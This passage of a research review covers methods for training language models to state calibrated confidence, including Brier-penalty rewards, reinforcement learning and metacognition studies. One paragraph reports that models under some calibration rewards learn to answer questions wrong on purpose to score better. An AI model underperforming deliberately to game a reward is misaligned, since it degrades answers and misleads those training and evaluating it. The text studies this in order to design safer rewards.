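Here $q_i$ is the probability of stating $i$%, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of stating 90% and a 30% chance of stating 50%, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64 for a wrong answer and 0.08 for a right one. The table gives the ECE of three models trained on HotpotQA, whose questions usually require several steps of reasoning. The last two columns are averages over four sets of questions from outside the training data.

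| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other sets, before | Other sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Li and colleagues prove that a model with the lowest possible penalty would always state the available number closest to its true chance of being right. Qwen remained far from that ideal, even on the kind of question used in training. The method also improved AUROC, so the gains didn't come only from lowering every number.

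### Rewarding the answer and the number together

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives a model no reason to state its doubts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance $p$, its average reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This grows with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

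Some rewards that include a Brier penalty favor deliberately wrong answers. On a question that a model would get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt at 30% confidence scores −0.21 on average under the Brier penalty alone, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0. Adding the reward for correctness raises the honest attempt's average to 0.09, so the model no longer gains by failing on purpose. If the penalty counts double, that average falls to −0.12, and the deliberately wrong answer scores higher again.

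Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe in this sense. They found that models learn to fail some questions in practical datasets deliberately when the reward allows it. Some safe rewards still punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to err in the direction punished less. So a model's remaining bias can come from the details of its reward.

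Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA in which each question came with eight paragraphs, but one or both of the relevant ones were often missing. They then tested the model on this dataset and six others.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
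| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The middle row is what we would expect from a model that states 100% confidence almost every time. Its ECE matches its error rate on both tests, and its AUROC is exactly 0.50. Ordinary reinforcement learning had apparently left the model stating near-total confidence by default, and the calibration reward corrected this while reducing accuracy little or not at all.

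The HotpotQA result is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because any capable reader can see that a paragraph is missing and expect a wrong answer. The other datasets didn't have paragraphs removed, so the AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence that the model learned something general. But an ECE of 0.21 means that its confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. On mathematics, a separate round of training gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 with the ordinary reward.

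Newer methods keep the Brier penalty but apply it differently. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) optimizes the stated number separately from the answer, and proves that the ideal number would average out to the model's success rate on each question, which is actual knowledge as defined earlier. The proof concerns only the average for a question, so it doesn't guarantee that right answers to that question get higher numbers than wrong ones.

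### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

A model can therefore learn to state numbers that better predict its accuracy, but this doesn't show what those numbers follow. The most direct study of that question is *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, by Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer. They trained ten open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA (a large set of medical exam questions), and a set of arithmetic problems such as 48213 × 87. They held back whole topics for testing, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

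The models answered without reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it assigned to the correct option, so there was no need to sample answers. The researchers also calculated output consistency from the probabilities of all $M$ options:

$$C=1-\frac{H}{\log_2 M}$$

$H$ is the entropy of those probabilities in bits. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four options, its consistency is 0. If it puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if it favours the right option and 0.01 if it favours a wrong one. Questions that a model reliably gets wrong therefore show whether its confidence follows accuracy or consistency.

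Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the held-back topics, but confidence was measured differently. For the first figure, a model had to write a percentage straight after the prompt, without the conversation format that instruction-tuned models normally use. For the second, the researchers used a probe trained together with a modified copy of the model. That copy could no longer answer questions. The improvement therefore reflects both the training and a more sensitive measure, and it doesn't show that a model can answer a question and also state its confidence as accurately as the probe measured it.

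The main findings compare what the trained confidence follows on different questions, so this problem doesn't affect them. The results for Qwen3.5-9B show the pattern clearly:

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

When the model reliably chose the same wrong option on a medical question, its accuracy was close to zero, but its confidence was often far too high. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of a random guess, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many of the medical questions.

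Yax and colleagues explain the difference by how close the test questions were to the training data. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a single digit, and the training data included additions and subtractions of the same size as well as harder multiplications. Ophthalmology is much further from the other medical topics. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence switched to following consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence tended to be to consistency relative to accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). The models also learned to follow consistency earlier in training.

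The Brier calculation helps explain why training for accuracy can produce this result. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions it answers consistently and can't tell which of those answers are wrong. The number with the lowest penalty is then 80% for all of them, including the 20% it always gets wrong. On questions close to its training data, the model can also use what it has learned about how well it does on such questions. In arithmetic, the operation and the number of digits also indicate how hard a problem is.

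The researchers describe confidence that follows the model's consistency as a form of first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state. When they read confidence from the middle of the network, it still followed consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so the trained copy wasn't just reading consistency off the output layer. However, they didn't test whether a different model could predict the same consistency from the question. Predictors trained on other models' answers can do about as well as a model judging itself, so some of what looks like first-person knowledge could be a sense of which questions models in general answer consistently.

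Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect errors it makes consistently, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. That may be too pessimistic, since the probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* identified some such errors. But those probes read the activations after the model had answered, whereas here the model had only the question and the options. The results also come from small models with compressed weights that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Larger models that reason might detect more of their errors.

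### Does the skill carry over?

If training improves a model's self-assessment, the model should also get better at other tasks that depend on it, such as comparing two questions or deciding whether to answer. It may not improve at these tasks if training only teaches it to write better numbers.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the other, it judged which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

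To set targets for the ratings, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, measured how many agreed, and looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right. If 80% of the samples agreed and such answers were right 65% of the time, the target was 65%. This training deliberately taught the models to report their consistency, rescaled to match accuracy, so a wrong answer that a model gave consistently would still get a high target.

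The training improved the ratings considerably. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while accuracy across the three training subjects hardly changed. The ratings also improved, though by less, on medical, legal and common-misconception questions not used in training.

The improvement did not reliably carry over to the other task. After different kinds of training on the same three subjects, GPT-4.1-mini chose the question on which its sampled answers were more consistent. The table shows how well it did this, measured by AUROC.

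| New questions | No training | Trained to compare | Trained to rate | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Medicine | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Law | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Training on either ratings or comparisons improved performance on the other task in only one case, when training on ratings helped GPT-4.1-mini choose the medical question it would answer correctly (0.66 to 0.74). Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one uncertainty signal. That is plausible, but both routines could draw on the same signal, with each kind of training teaching the model to use it in only one format. Training on both tasks worked better than training on one for GPT-4.1-mini, but didn't improve Llama's comparisons.

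*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) found that training Llama-3.1-8B on a version of the Delegate Game also made its stated confidence follow its uncertainty more closely, although the training labels were only "answer" and "delegate". Steering the model's activations along related directions changed its stated confidence but left its accuracy largely intact.

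Uncertainty here means how widely the model spread its probability over the answer options in a separate run. The result is therefore evidence that stated confidence can move closer to what the model believes it knows, but not that the model got better at exposing confident mistakes. In most of the models that Ackerman tested without such training, decisions in the Delegate Game already followed this uncertainty more closely than stated confidence did. Training on decisions may therefore draw on a signal that the models were not reporting. It may also help that delegation, like a confidence rating, involves judging one question at a time, whereas a comparison involves two.

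In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to report, yes or no, whether they knew the answer to a trivia question. Each model answered the question in one conversation and gave its report in another. It earned one point for a right answer and another if its report matched the result. The researchers made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each one, and moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. Conventional training would have had difficulty with a score that depends on two separate conversations.

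Gemma 3 4B improved most. The published rates imply that before training it answered "yes" for 20% of the questions it got right and 19% of those it got wrong, so its reports barely distinguished the two. After training, the figures were 69% and 33%. Type 2 d′, which measures how far apart the two rates are, rose from 0.04 to 0.92. Fleming and Lau's warning about that measure applies here too, but the AUROCs also rose, reaching about 0.75 in all three Qwen models that Park and colleagues tested.

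Some of this skill carried over to a format that training never used. When the prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, Qwen2.5 3B made the appropriate choice on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

In one test, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from 1% to 52%, but its type 2 d′ stayed at about 0.2. Training its self-reports on ordinary trivia then raised type 2 d′ on the fictional questions to 0.65. The researchers take this as evidence that the model consults what it has newly learned.

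The improvement looks less impressive in the published figures. After the last step, the model got 51.09% of the fictional questions right, so saying "no" every time it was asked whether it knew the answer would have matched its results on 48.91% of them. The published match is 48.97%. Given the type 2 d′ of 0.65, this is possible only if the model said "yes" to far fewer than 1% of the questions, so the improvement depends on a few replies. The model had learned about half the answers but denied knowing nearly all of them. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that a model's self-assessment can lag behind its new knowledge.

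### A planned experiment that failed

Small models tend to state near-maximum confidence, and in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B not to. Before this training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57% of the questions right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for the entropy of its first answer token and 0.84 for the best probe, so better information was available inside the network.

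Cacioli set the method and success criteria in advance. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number correct into a target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right.

The training made the results worse. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and the share of near-maximum ratings rose to 98.4%. The plan required stopping at this point. The filter caused the problem. Gemma had usually got either all ten answers right or none, so removing the questions with wrong answers removed nearly all the low targets. The model could then do well in training by always stating 95%.

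Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 in a control experiment that assigned the same targets to questions at random, so the model had learned more than a new format. But the model now used essentially two numbers. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77% were right. It was quite good at sorting its answers into two groups, but its numbers were about 17 points too extreme in both.

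This result is exploratory, since Cacioli changed the method after seeing the failure, and it comes from one training run of one model. It does show that a model can't learn to state low confidence from data that contains almost no examples of it. It is less clear whether the model learned to report its consistency, as the paper's title suggests. The targets were based on the number of correct answers, checked against an answer key, so they measured knowledge rather than consistency. A question the model got wrong all ten times got a target of 5%, even if the model gave the same answer every time. Cacioli also notes that the model may have learned to recognize superficial features of questions it always gets right or wrong.

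The transfer to MMLU is hard to interpret. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, but accuracy also rose from 54% to 77%, and it is implausible that 2,000 trivia questions taught the model that much. The model had also changed how it wrote its answers, so Cacioli had to use a different program to read them. The control model doesn't resolve this, because only 66 of its 498 replies were readable.

Accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points in the second attempt, almost exactly as much as in the first, so the wrong answers in the training data probably weren't the cause. The fall means the training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence, and some of the higher AUROC could come from answers that are easier to rate. Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat its original answers and add only a new number. Lin and colleagues had kept GPT-3's answers fixed in this way, so any improvement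 had to come from the confidence it stated.
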